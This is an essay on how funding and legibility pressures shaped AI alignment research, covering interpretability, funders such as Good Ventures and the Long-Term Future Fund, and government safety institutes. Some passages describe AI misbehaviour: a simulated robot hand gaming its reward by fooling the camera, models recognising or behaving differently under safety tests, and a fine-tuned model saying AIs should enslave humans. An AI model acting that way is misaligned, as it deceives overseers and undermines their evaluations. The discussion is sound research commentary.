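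Ngo argues that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intended shouldn't be trusted with power, though he doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. Incentives matter more than motives for which agendas survive, and a reply from Jan Kulveit describes those incentives well. In early 2023 his research group in Prague noticed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to think in writing. The group chose not to write them up and carried on with its theory of agents. It then had trouble keeping staff and getting grants, although its funding improved in 2026. Kulveit's explanation is that nobody gets credit for steps they didn't take. This kind of restraint is also hard for funders to see.

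### Measuring the overlap

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, tried to measure how far safety research had merged with ordinary progress in AI. The researchers gave many models standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined each model's results into one capability score. They then checked how closely the models' results on various safety tests followed that score. When results on a safety test follow it closely, a company can report progress on safety simply by releasing a more capable model.

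One of the researchers, commenting under Ngo's essay, said that about half of the safety tests correlated strongly with general capability. The correlated tests included those of how well a model satisfies human preferences, which is what RLHF trains for. More capable models did worse on some others, such as tests of whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge about weapons. Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone proposing a safety test report its correlation with capability instead of arguing that the test is relevant.

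This supports Ngo's complaint that the line between the two kinds of research has blurred, but a strong correlation doesn't make a test worthless. A model has to understand an instruction before it can follow it, so some real improvements in alignment will come with capability. Marks thinks progress on alignment will almost inevitably speed up work on capabilities in turn, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, and fixing them makes AI easier to sell. A weak correlation can also mislead, since a test that scored models at random would be uncorrelated with capability but wouldn't measure safety.

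The recommendation would make safety agendas legible in a different way, since a grantmaker who can't judge an agenda could at least see whether companies were likely to do the work anyway. However, the figures are getting old. One reader asked for results on models from 2025 and 2026, and the pattern across the 2024 models may no longer hold.

### Three translations

Some alignment ideas lost more than others when researchers restated them for machine learning. Ngo gave different verdicts on three of them in February 2026.

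Ngo is hardest on "goal misgeneralization", the new name for inner misalignment. In a typical experiment, an agent learns to play a video game in which a coin is always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters move the coin, the agent ignores it and runs to the right. They call this a mistake because they wanted the agent to get the coin, but the training had rewarded getting the coin and running right equally. Ngo objects to the name because of this ambiguity. The experiment is still useful because it lets sceptics see an agent keep its skills in a new setting while pursuing something nobody wanted.

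Ngo judges "out-of-context reasoning" more favourably because of the experiments it led to, though with less confidence. Owain Evans and others use the term for a model's ability to act on facts from its training that don't appear in the request. For example, a model trained on documents saying that a certain chatbot always answers in German might answer in German when told that it is that chatbot. This ability is a small, measurable part of what alignment researchers call situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it. A model with enough situational awareness could recognise a safety test from descriptions of such tests in its training data.

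The third agenda is weak-to-strong generalisation, from the OpenAI team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. People may one day have to supervise AIs more capable than themselves. To study a similar problem, the team trained a large model on labels from a much smaller one, mistakes included, and measured how far the large model surpassed the small one. Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, and the large one would get 90% if it trained on correct answers. If it gets 75% after training on the small model's answers, it has recovered half of the gap. In the paper, published in December 2023, GPT-4 recovered a good part of the gap on language tasks after training on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2.

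Ngo thought weak-to-strong generalisation was unpromising from the start and told colleagues at OpenAI so, but regrets not saying it publicly. A commenter on his post recalled that the whole point had been to describe alignment in terms that let machine-learning researchers contribute, and thought this hadn't worked. OpenAI tried to attract those researchers in the same month by offering $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI, with weak-to-strong generalisation among the suggested topics.

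Legibility was not enough to make this agenda flourish. It had a clear score, experiments that a university could afford, a famous company behind it and funding for newcomers. Two years later, at most about 20 people were working on it, by Arb Research's estimate. The break-up of the OpenAI team in 2024 must have hurt, but the agenda should have been able to survive that if outsiders had really adopted it. Many of them probably found the analogy weak, since a small model's mistakes may not resemble the mistakes people would make about a superhuman AI.

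MIRI also made translations. Ngo's example is its paper formalising why AIs with very different goals might all seek power and resources. He doesn't think the paper was very useful, but he doubts that it confused many people.

### A paper that was too speculative

Ngo's own main attempt at translation was "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", which he wrote with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. It argues that a very capable AI trained by present methods might secretly exploit flaws in its reward, develop goals that reach far beyond its training tasks, and seek power to achieve them. It cites early signs of each in existing systems, such as a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball.

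The conference chair who overruled the favourable reviewers and called the paper "too speculative" had a point. The early signs are real, but the paper's most important step is from modest goals to goals ambitious enough to threaten civilisation, and no existing system could demonstrate that step. However, if researchers accept only what existing systems can demonstrate, they can't discuss the danger until it arrives.

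ICLR, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, later accepted a version of the paper for its 2024 meeting. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared since the first draft, so the paper could draw on better examples, and the audience had become more willing to listen. Chance may also have helped, given how often two committees at NeurIPS disagreed about the same paper. But the earlier rejection wasn't simply chance, because the chair overruled good reviews for a stated reason. The rejection delayed the paper and probably led to a good deal of rewriting. A doctoral student who needed a publication that year might have chosen a safer topic.

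### Interpretability

Interpretability was on the margins of the field when *Concrete Problems* came out, even though Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, later became interpretability's best-known advocate. *Concrete Problems* gives "transparency" one line, in a list of related topics that includes privacy and fairness. Ngo recalls that machine-learning researchers at the time firmly believed neural networks were black boxes.

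In his early work, Olah and his collaborators generated images that strongly activated particular parts of a vision network, and traced how parts that respond to curves or edges combine into parts that respond to whole objects. After he helped found Anthropic in 2021, his team turned to language models. They found "induction heads", small mechanisms that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it last time will follow again. Outsiders could check these findings and enjoy the pictures. The work didn't depend on any view about superintelligence, so a researcher who thought AI risk was nonsense could happily do it.

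By the mid-2020s, interpretability had its own workshop at a major conference and teams at the leading companies, and it accounted for about a quarter of the outputs in Arb Research's 2025 list. Safety researchers who otherwise agree on little tend to like it. Ngo thinks agent foundations and interpretability are about the only two parts of AI safety that are robustly good. Interpretability is probably the best example of an agenda that became respectable without giving up its original question, at least for its first ten years.

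The question turned out to be very hard, though. Much of the later work used sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's tangled internal activity into separate, recognisable concepts. They produced striking demonstrations, but in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that they were worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. In December the team, led by Neel Nanda, announced a turn to "pragmatic" interpretability. It would largely give up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. It would judge methods by whether they helped on tasks with measurable results, and use a simple method whenever it worked as well as an elegant one.

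Ngo's reply divided alignment research into three kinds. Some is mainly useful politically, for instance by producing evidence that worries a minister. Some is engineering, which fixes faults in models without explaining them. He wants more of the third kind, science, which could reveal something basic about intelligence and, if it succeeded, would let people know in advance that a system was safe. He thought the older interpretability research was aimed at science, while the pragmatic version was aimed at engineering and might drift into politics. For example, a project to stop models from behaving differently when tested could become a way to get better evidence to show company leaders.

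Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, answered that the great majority of progress comes from what Ngo calls engineering. He argued that monitoring a model's written reasoning, or containing a model that might be hostile, could determine whether a catastrophe happens even if nobody can prove beforehand that it will work. Ngo accepted that such work might reduce the risk, but thought this would take luck. Shah also saw a real chance that any given approach would make things worse, but expected the approaches together to do much more good than harm.

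The DeepMind team gave disappointing results as its reason for exchanging a long scientific project for results that anyone can score. It could point to particular disappointments, as researchers who change their own minds should be able to do, though the decision superficially resembles a response to legibility pressure. Marks argues more generally that practical applications are a good way to find out which interpretability insights are real, because many researchers in the field themselves think it is full of poor work and illusory progress. He thinks Ngo undervalues visible progress and glamorises the invisible kind. Ngo answers that asking only whether a method works yields very little information, and that Darwin learned more by staring at birds and beetles that other people found ordinary.

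Marks's argument is a problem for the view that only outsiders need evaluability. Interpretability researchers are about as well placed as anyone to judge their own field, and some of them found they couldn't do so reliably without a practical test. Companies have also begun to use the results. A commenter on *What just happened?* pointed out that Anthropic's published safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a whole section on interpretability-based methods. Another commenter offered to bet at nine to one that people will look back and agree that no technique of this period came close to tracking deception reliably.

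## Case histories of outsider projects

Most interpretability researchers had an employer paying them while they found out which methods worked. Someone with an unusual idea and no employer has to find a donor first, and without a university or company as intermediary, that donor is directly associated with whatever the person later says or does. If the reputational risk of association affects which alignment work survives, the effect should be easiest to see in outsider projects.

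### Three funders of unusual work

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017, when few donors funded AI safety research, and specialised in small, early-stage projects. Its managers judged applications part-time and spent most of their working hours doing the kinds of work they funded. One manager took charge of each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Others could add scores, and the fund made the grant if the average score was above a threshold.

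The fund grew quickly. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former chair, it made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020, from 211 applications. From March 2022 to March 2023 it made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, from 878 applications. The share of applications it funded rose from 16% to 30%, and the average grant stayed below $40,000.

Averaging scores disadvantages proposals that divide opinion. If four managers give a strange proposal 5, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1.75, below even the 2.0 to 2.5 threshold the fund used for most of its history. By 2023 the threshold was 2.9, so a proposal averaging 2.6 would have been rejected that year but funded a few years earlier.

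The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives more weight to a single enthusiast. Oliver Habryka helped build its method, the S-Process, and explained it in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of the funding site Manifund:

1. Several recommenders each say in what order they would fund the applicants, and how much each applicant should get before the next one becomes a better use of money.
2. Software works out where any given sum would go if a funder followed a particular recommender.
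3. The funder looks at the results and the reasoning, then decides how much to give through each recommender. The funder can still give nothing.

If a recommender ranks a strange proposal first, it gets funded as soon as the funder gives her any money to allocate, even if nobody else likes it. This design works well for agendas that most people find odd.

In practice, an applicant in 2025 was guaranteed consideration only if someone first approved a "speculation grant", a quick early payment from a person with a small budget. Recommenders are also short of time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has been a recommender four times, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the latest round had over 200 applications even after this first filter, and that recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. In that time a recommender can recognise an applicant's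 name, but probably can't follow a theory they haven't seen before. Mowshowitz always spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt rushed.

Habryka also told Chen that the fund's managers had become "risk averse". In 2026 they froze speculation grants to groups doing advocacy rather than research. His rough guess was that this delayed $3 million to $10 million for about 25 organisations. He was about to launch a competing platform, so he had some reason to dwell on the fund's faults.

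The FTX Future Fund, the boldest of the three, opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange and lasted less than a year. Its staff made large grants and held an open call. They also gave budgets to more than a hundred outside "regrantors", who could recommend people they knew of, so an unknown researcher needed to impress only one regrantor.

### The collapse of FTX

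FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. People who had already been paid might have to return the money, because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes recover its recent gifts. The Alignment Research Center could decide to return its $1.25 million and carry on, which would have been harder for somebody living on a one-year stipend.

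Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, had bought a Berkeley hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, and begun turning it into a conference venue before FTX collapsed. Afterwards, Lightcone didn't know whether FTX's estate would ask for money back. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thinks that the venue turned out to be worth building, but that nobody would have risked funding it in advance without FTX.

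FTX's collapse increased the reputational risk of association for everyone who remained. Habryka wrote that with money scarcer, it mattered even more to be seen as reasonable and competent. Dustin Moskovitz, now by far the largest donor, found that outsiders treated him as one more follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview. He had also hoped that FTX was the start of a wider group of donors, but later wrote that "Tomorrow, there will be more of us" no longer felt true.

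A funder's fraud, which had nothing to do with the merits of the grantees' research, ended some projects at random and made the surviving funders more careful about the rest.

### Making alignment "seem legit"

From August 2021 to March 2023, Lightcone ran an office in Berkeley where independent researchers could work alongside small organisations. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month, and perhaps 500 to 600 people used the office in all. Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace published their messages explaining why Lightcone closed it in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023).

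Habryka and Pace chose to close the office; no funder forced them to. Habryka had lost confidence that the community around it was making the world safer, partly because of FTX and partly because he thought safety-minded people had helped start the leading AI companies. Pace also had practical complaints, including the cost of running two sites and the small number of new collaborations. The closure is therefore poor evidence that funders drop odd projects.

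The messages are better evidence of how concern for respectability affected the community from within. Habryka said he had felt strong social pressure to keep out "interesting but socially slightly awkward people", had given in to it, and thought this was probably a terrible mistake. Influential people had privately asked him to delete or moderate LessWrong posts, apparently for reputational reasons, without first arguing against what the posts said. One such post was about OpenAI not taking alignment seriously. He also worried that he had narrowed what people felt able to discuss on LessWrong by making it look respectable. He suspected he was somewhat biased, since people often find elaborate reasons to dislike their surroundings becoming more professional.

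Habryka's most disputed claim was that a "really substantial fraction" of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make alignment "seem legit". In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a reader called Thomas estimated the share at 10–20% and thought most of those people were open about it. Habryka said he would include all of DeepMind's alignment work in that category, though he liked some of the results.

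Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, agreed that a "non-trivial portion" of the work there, especially his own, was meant to make alignment credible, and said he stood by that. But he called it "pretty wild" to describe all of the work that way, and listed projects on supervising capable AIs, interpretability and deception. Habryka answered that he meant people's motives, not how they divided their time. He thought most of the motivation at DeepMind was to convince colleagues that the problem was real.

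Another commenter noticed that part of the disagreement is about who belongs to the field. If it includes everyone at Anthropic who works on making models more capable, Habryka's fraction will be much larger than Thomas's. "Seem legit" also covers both honest persuasion, such as showing sceptical colleagues a real example of an AI exploiting a loophole, and deception, such as presenting work as progress on alignment when it isn't. One reader listed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" among attempts to look legitimate, and thought all of them had some good in them but had backfired by avoiding the most frightening part of the subject.

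Shah's admission is still useful because it comes from someone doing the work. He confirmed that the opinions of people outside alignment influenced which projects he chose, and he thought they should.

### Good Ventures withdraws

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, stopped paying for several kinds of work that Open Philanthropy had been funding on its behalf. Good Ventures said the cuts came to less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area, but it did not name the areas it was cutting. Readers discussing *An update from Good Ventures* on the Effective Altruism Forum pieced together a partial list: wild animal and invertebrate welfare, gene editing, and "digital minds", the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. The cuts also affected some AI safety work, including Lightcone's.

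The foundation said the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work" and that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good. Few funders say openly that they are dropping work for reasons other than merit. The foundation said its areas together took too much of its leaders' time and energy, and that it wanted to concentrate on work they felt "more bought in" to.

The consequences reached beyond LessWrong. In a later forum post, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, one person said they believed the research group Rethink Priorities had lost significant money for its work on digital sentience. Other donors had replaced some of it for a year or two but had made no long-term commitments.

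Lightcone had begun losing funding earlier. Open Philanthropy had given it $4.5 million over two years (*Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*), but the next award was $2.96 million over two years (*Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023*, 2023). That included a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything except LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. Closing the offices saved more over two years than the difference between the awards, so the smaller total isn't in itself a sign of hostility. But Habryka says that after six months of delays Open Philanthropy told him it wouldn't fund his other work, without ever asking what that work would cost.

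The other work included Lightspeed Grants, a quick funding programme paid for mainly by Tallinn. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* described the problem of "donor-chicken", in which each donor waits for another to go first. Habryka hoped the programme would attract new donors so that the field depended less on one. Moskovitz said he wanted this too and was sorry if Open Philanthropy had discouraged it.

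### Reputation or time

Habryka and Moskovitz argued at length in the forum discussion about how much the 2024 cuts had to do with reputation.

| Point in dispute | Moskovitz | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Was it about reputation? | "PR risk" is "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame" | The cuts would cost more goodwill than they saved, because "people value intellectual integrity a lot" |
| What was scarce? | Energy, attention and political influence, which are "more finite than capital" | Billionaires can buy yachts without defending them, so they needn't defend every grant |
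| How did the cuts work? | "Broad strokes were pragmatically needed" | They amounted to "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" |

Moskovitz accepted that reputation played a part. He thought research on digital minds encouraged people to see AI safety as a worry about conscious machines, as in the *Terminator* films. He also recalled that many people in San Francisco disliked him for supporting a controversial district attorney. His only connection with the attorney was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later backed the attorney.

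Some of his reasons had little to do with what other people thought. He had considered insect welfare for a long time and still wasn't convinced that it was a better use of money than helping chickens or pigs. He also felt personally responsible for what his money funded. He didn't want to find "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed" and then discover that he had paid for it.

The shortage of time was real, but it mostly affected Moskovitz and Tuna. Open Philanthropy employed people to evaluate grants, and a donor who only lacked time could leave the decisions to them. Moskovitz said he had disagreed with the results too often to do that. He had once suggested endowing an independent group to make the unusual grants, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible, and he agreed. His concerns about reputation and responsibility therefore ruled out the obvious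 ways to save time.

This helps explain why the cuts fell on kinds of work and groups of people instead of on individual bad grants. Moskovitz said he had first tried a "scalpel", but couldn't predict from his first impression of a grant whether it would cause trouble. In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast interview, Habryka claimed that a project now had to be *obviously* harmless to Good Ventures' reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with the foundation to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to appear but sent a written reply. If Habryka is right, an outsider project that wouldn't embarrass anyone could still lose its funding because it would take too long to show that it was harmless.

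A commenter on the forum pointed out that nearly all the bad press about effective altruism had concerned areas that Good Ventures was still funding. Moskovitz replied that he believed in "less is less", meaning that fewer controversial projects would bring less criticism overall. Habryka thought that having fewer of them would also reduce support, because the stranger work had attracted other donors, including Tallinn.

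The episode is some of the clearest public evidence in the field of reputational harm from association, and it shows how the field's largest donor behaved towards work he found burdensome to defend. But most of the areas on the readers' list weren't alignment research, and the episode doesn't show that a promising alignment agenda ended as a result.

### A partial reopening

By October 2025, Good Ventures was again willing to consider grants for work on digital minds and for a wider range of AI policy work from the political right. Open Philanthropy said this wasn't a huge change because it was already working more with other donors.

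In July 2026, Habryka launched a funding platform based on the S-Process. *Lightcone Commons* listed Moskovitz as tentatively giving about $5 million in the first round, and Tallinn $10 million if others matched it. The evaluators included Yudkowsky and Soares. Donors can't block one another's grants, though Habryka may refuse to process a payment through his own nonprofit.

The arrangement addresses several of Moskovitz's complaints. He can see where his money would go before he commits it, and he shares the cost of popular projects with other donors. It still takes time, and Habryka suggests about 10 hours for a donor who needs to work out which evaluators to trust and 50 for one who wants to pick projects directly. Moskovitz may also have changed his mind about some of the people involved. Either way, two years after he stopped funding Lightcone, he was prepared to give money through it,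 so an association that seems too burdensome can become acceptable again.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed the same year, for almost the opposite reason to Good Ventures' cuts. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), the fund's head wrote that many of the grants its managers had been most excited about also created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hosted the fund. These grants went to individuals, companies or work close to policy, or could harm the centre's reputation. The head had gradually begun to consider only what the centre could comfortably handle, and thought this trade was reasonable for the centre but did not want to make it.

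Other reasons were that the managers had work they thought more valuable and that there were many more funders than in 2017. The fund planned to put up to three-quarters of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons and the rest into a new fund for early-stage AI projects. Its history suggests that a funder can like unusual people and still move away from funding them, because paying an individual takes more paperwork than paying a university.

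### AI Safety Camp and Refine

Volunteers started AI Safety Camp in 2018 for people who wanted to try alignment research without first getting a job in it. Participants join a small team, usually online and part-time, and work for a few months on a project that a team leader has proposed. Many of the projects would be hard to place in a university department.

In early 2024 AI Safety Camp's organisers warned that its ninth camp might be the last, because they had no money for another. The Long-Term Future Fund had supported the camp in its early years but had stopped. An evaluation the organisers commissioned from Arb Research estimated that the camp produced new researchers for low tens of thousands of dollars each. That is cheap compared with a year's salary, but the estimate depends on guessing who would have entered the field anyway, and it is little evidence of whether their research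 was good. The organisers then raised enough from individual donors to continue, and ran further camps in 2025 and 2026.

A funder could reasonably have read the same evaluation and declined to fund the camp. By 2024 the field had more would-be researchers than paid positions, and other programmes offered full-time training with well-known mentors. The camp's survival mainly shows that a cheap project run by determined people can continue without a large funder's approval.

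Adam Shimi ran Refine in 2022 at Conjecture, a London AI startup, which funded it. He thought alignment had too few basic approaches, so he chose five people with unusual backgrounds and gave them about three months to develop their own. He concluded that Refine hadn't produced the distinctly new research directions he wanted and ended it after one group.

Refine had money and an organiser who wanted strange ideas, so legibility pressure can't easily explain its disappointing results. Three months may have been too short, the organiser may have picked the wrong people, or new approaches may be rare. One member, Tamsin Leake, later developed QACI, which attracted funding for a while before dropping off Arb Research's list.

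### Language models as characters

One idea that began largely outside the main institutions did reach the AI companies. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus argued in the essay "Simulators" that a language model is better understood as a simulator than as an agent with goals. It learns to continue text, and to do that well it has to imitate whoever might have written the text. The chatbot people talk to is one of many characters, or personas, it could play.

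Others developed the idea. Cleo Nardo suggested in 2023 that training a model to play a well-behaved character may make the opposite character easier to bring out, since many stories have heroes who turn out to be villains. In 2025 the blogger nostalgebraist argued that companies had trained models to play an AI assistant without properly working out who that assistant was. These writers weren't equally isolated, since Janus wrote "Simulators," the best-known version of the idea, while employed at Conjecture.

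Academic recognition came fairly quickly. In 2023 Murray Shanahan, of Google DeepMind and Imperial College London, and two colleagues published an article in *Nature* that described chatbots as playing roles. Experiments took longer. In early 2025 Owain Evans's group trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AIs should enslave humans.

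The hostile answers make more sense if the model had inferred what kind of character secretly sabotages people's software, and started playing that character everywhere, than if it had merely learned to write bad code. The same study supports this reading, because the hostile answers largely disappeared when the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class.

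Company researchers followed within months. A team at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponded to a "toxic persona" and helped control the effect. Researchers at Anthropic found similar patterns for traits such as flattery and used them to predict how training would change a model's character.

People in the field still disagree about how much credit the original writers deserve. Ngo named Janus, nostalgebraist, Nardo and another writer, Fiora, as outsiders whose ideas companies were beginning to adopt. A commenter, Leo, replied that the persona work seemed to be "unfalsifiable just so stories" and had produced nothing of value. He now thought even typical safety work at companies did more good. Another commenter thought the persona idea had guided and helped explain research like Evans's, but was unsure how much. A third denied that Anthropic was only now taking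 personas seriously, and said that in its recent papers the company was largely trying to make the idea understandable to other companies.

Leo's complaint is fair for much of the early writing, because almost anything a model does can be described as playing some character. The security-class comparison is harder to dismiss, because it could have come out the other way. But the persona explanation mostly came after the surprising result. A stronger test would be to predict, before running the experiment, which kinds of narrow training will affect the rest of a model's behaviour.

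The idea seems to have spread to AI companies because their researchers read the same websites as the outsiders and eventually had the models and tools to test it. Restating it in more respectable terms also played some part. The idea's survival does not mean that the people who proposed it found steady support.

### The projects without a record

Projects like this one are easy to find because they succeeded. The Long-Term Future Fund received 615 more applications between March 2022 and March 2023 than it funded, and no public list shows what happened to the applicants it did not fund. Some probably found other money, and some had bad ideas. Others may have had good ideas that never became known, and gone back to ordinary jobs.

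Funders have honest reasons for keeping such records private. *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, but fictionalises them to protect the applicants. One was for six months' pay to continue independent research that included detecting deception. The examples show what sort of project was borderline, but readers can't use them to find out what happened to a real one.

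A commenter on Ngo's essay described one failure in passing. The commenter wanted to apply to alignment a branch of cognitive science that treats thinking as dependent on the body and its surroundings. The people who understood the theory lacked the technical training, and it was foreign to those who had that training. The commenter said projects like this stopped because they had no realistic way to reach an audience. Poor fit seems to have ended this outsider's work before any funder could reject it, but the idea may also have been unpromising.

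The fund's own scores could provide a better test. Applicants just above and below the threshold should have been about equally promising on average, so comparing what they did over the next few years would show how much a small grant mattered. Comparing proposals the managers disagreed about with ones they all found mildly good would show whether the field lost good work because the fund averaged scores. Whoever made these comparisons would need the applicants' permission and would have to track down people who left alignment years ago.

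## What governments fund and what they ask for

Much of what Britain and the United States did in 2025 favoured alignment work that is easy to measure or looks like national security. One reason may be that ministers, unlike private donors, have to explain odd funding choices to a legislature and the press, often without knowing much about the subject. But the British government has also paid for some of the most abstract research in the field.

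### Two institutes change their names

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced at a security conference in Munich that the country's AI Safety Institute was becoming the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the new name reflects the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations".

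Kyle also said the institute's work wouldn't change, but some of it did. The institute set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and agreed to work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The government also ruled out work by the institute on bias and freedom of speech. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) took the defence partnership as a sign that ministers were turning to military and security uses of AI. However, the central worry of alignment research survived the change of name. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and said Britain couldn't ignore this.

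Three weeks after the announcement, the institute opened a Challenge Fund that looks much as the legibility claim predicts. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, it offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on subjects such as cyberattacks and misuse. Applicants had to show "clear pathways to impact". The institute normally paid grantees monthly in arrears, after they reported on agreed milestones, and expected updates against performance metrics. A theorist who might spend a year discovering that an idea doesn't work would find it hard to promise monthly milestones.

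In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave a more hostile explanation. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center stayed inside the government's standards agency and kept testing models, but it also had to compare American and rival countries' AI and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation.

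Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie thought the core mission would continue under a new name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness (*Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*).

The department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. "Demonstrable" is probably the most important word in the announcement for alignment researchers. A tester can check whether a model gives useful help with a weapon, but it is much harder to demonstrate today that a future model would hide its aims until nobody could stop it. The centre does have to look for covert, malicious behaviour, but the department mentioned this only in connection with adversaries'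 systems. The department has thus made evaluability part of an agency's instructions, although the centre mainly tests models and isn't a large source of research grants.

### American grants and audits

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American university science, opened a grant programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023. The programme had about $20 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and its first awards that autumn came to about $10.9 million. Applicants had to define precisely what their system guaranteed and support this with rigorous evidence, which could be a mathematical proof or analysis backed by experiments.

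The NSF was willing to pay for theory and chose projects by ordinary peer review. But it wanted guarantees about whole learning systems, so a theory of ideal reasoning not tied to an actual system would have been a poor fit. The programme was also partly privately funded, which makes it weaker evidence of what a government would choose by itself.

Even after the US government renamed its institute, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the military research agency DARPA to lead research on interpretability, on controlling AI systems and on making them resistant to attack. These are mostly empirical subjects with obvious security uses.

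Outside audits could push researchers further towards testing. In December 2026 Reuters reported that six US companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for their internal controls due by the end of January 2027. Auditors will need people who can run tests and defend the results. It is too early to tell whether alignment researchers are changing subject because of the audits, and checking internal controls may call for security and compliance specialists instead. Testing was also popular before the agreement, with evals making up about a quarter of the outputs in Arb Research's 2025 list.

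### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, five months after dropping "safety" from its name, the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research with an initial £15 million or just over from governments, companies and foundations. For comparison, Open Philanthropy spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

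The fund listed the subjects in its research agenda roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and invited work in complexity theory, information theory, economics and cognitive science. UK AISI said it had deliberately picked areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". A short forum post, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

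Many of the questions were about debate between AIs. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied a similar situation in which a weak verifier questions a far more powerful prover and tries not to be fooled. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI debate and was the institute's chief scientist, described one of the main obstacles in an interview with 80,000 Hours. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had run debates between people about physics problems, with a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that had a mistake in it, because the honest debater couldn't find the mistake either. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a flaw, and the dishonest one could demand to know where it was.

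Researchers found this problem by experiment, but it is easy to state mathematically. A theorist can ask whether any set of rules would let an honest debater win without unlimited ability, and can work on that without an AI model. This makes the problem attractive to complexity theorists who have never thought about alignment, and recruiting such people was roughly Irving's plan. He thought the best researchers from other fields weren't yet working on alignment, and that some of the missing ideas might be fairly shallow ones that a good theorist could find quickly.

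UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced 60 winners in February 2026, about one in thirteen applicants. By then new backers had raised total funding to £27 million, or roughly £450,000 per project, more than ten times the average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.

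The winners include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, well-known economists who are studying how rules, incentives and memory affect an AI's behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a way of training networks that borrows from physics. Their method should reach different solutions with known probabilities, which would make the outcome of training easier to predict than it is with current methods. The institute also funded LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which wants to build an AI that assesses hypotheses without pursuing goals of its own. Most of these projects began in 2026, so it is too soon to judge the research.

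The agenda's wording suited a security institute. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* asks how to stop AI systems from "carrying out actions that pose risks to our collective security", and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. An alignment researcher would recognise these as the old problems of control and alignment. This could be the kind of relabelling that would support the legibility claim. But nobody outside the government can tell whether ministers would have refused the money if the agenda had said "safety". The institute already employed Irving and his team, who wanted to fund this work anyway.

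The fund's future is less certain than it first seemed. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said, without giving a reason, that the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

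Meanwhile Irving and several colleagues had left to found Resolution, a nonprofit that combines theory with experiments. They think safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them empirical. Irving told 80,000 Hours that companies used to be "a bit dismissive of theory" and now say they want it, but still aren't doing it for cultural and historical reasons. He is recruiting theorists himself, so he has an interest in saying this. If he is right, a government office was for a while a better place for alignment theory than the companies were. Coefficient Giving, a private funder, has since awarded Resolution $160 million, about four times the funding of the whole Alignment Project.

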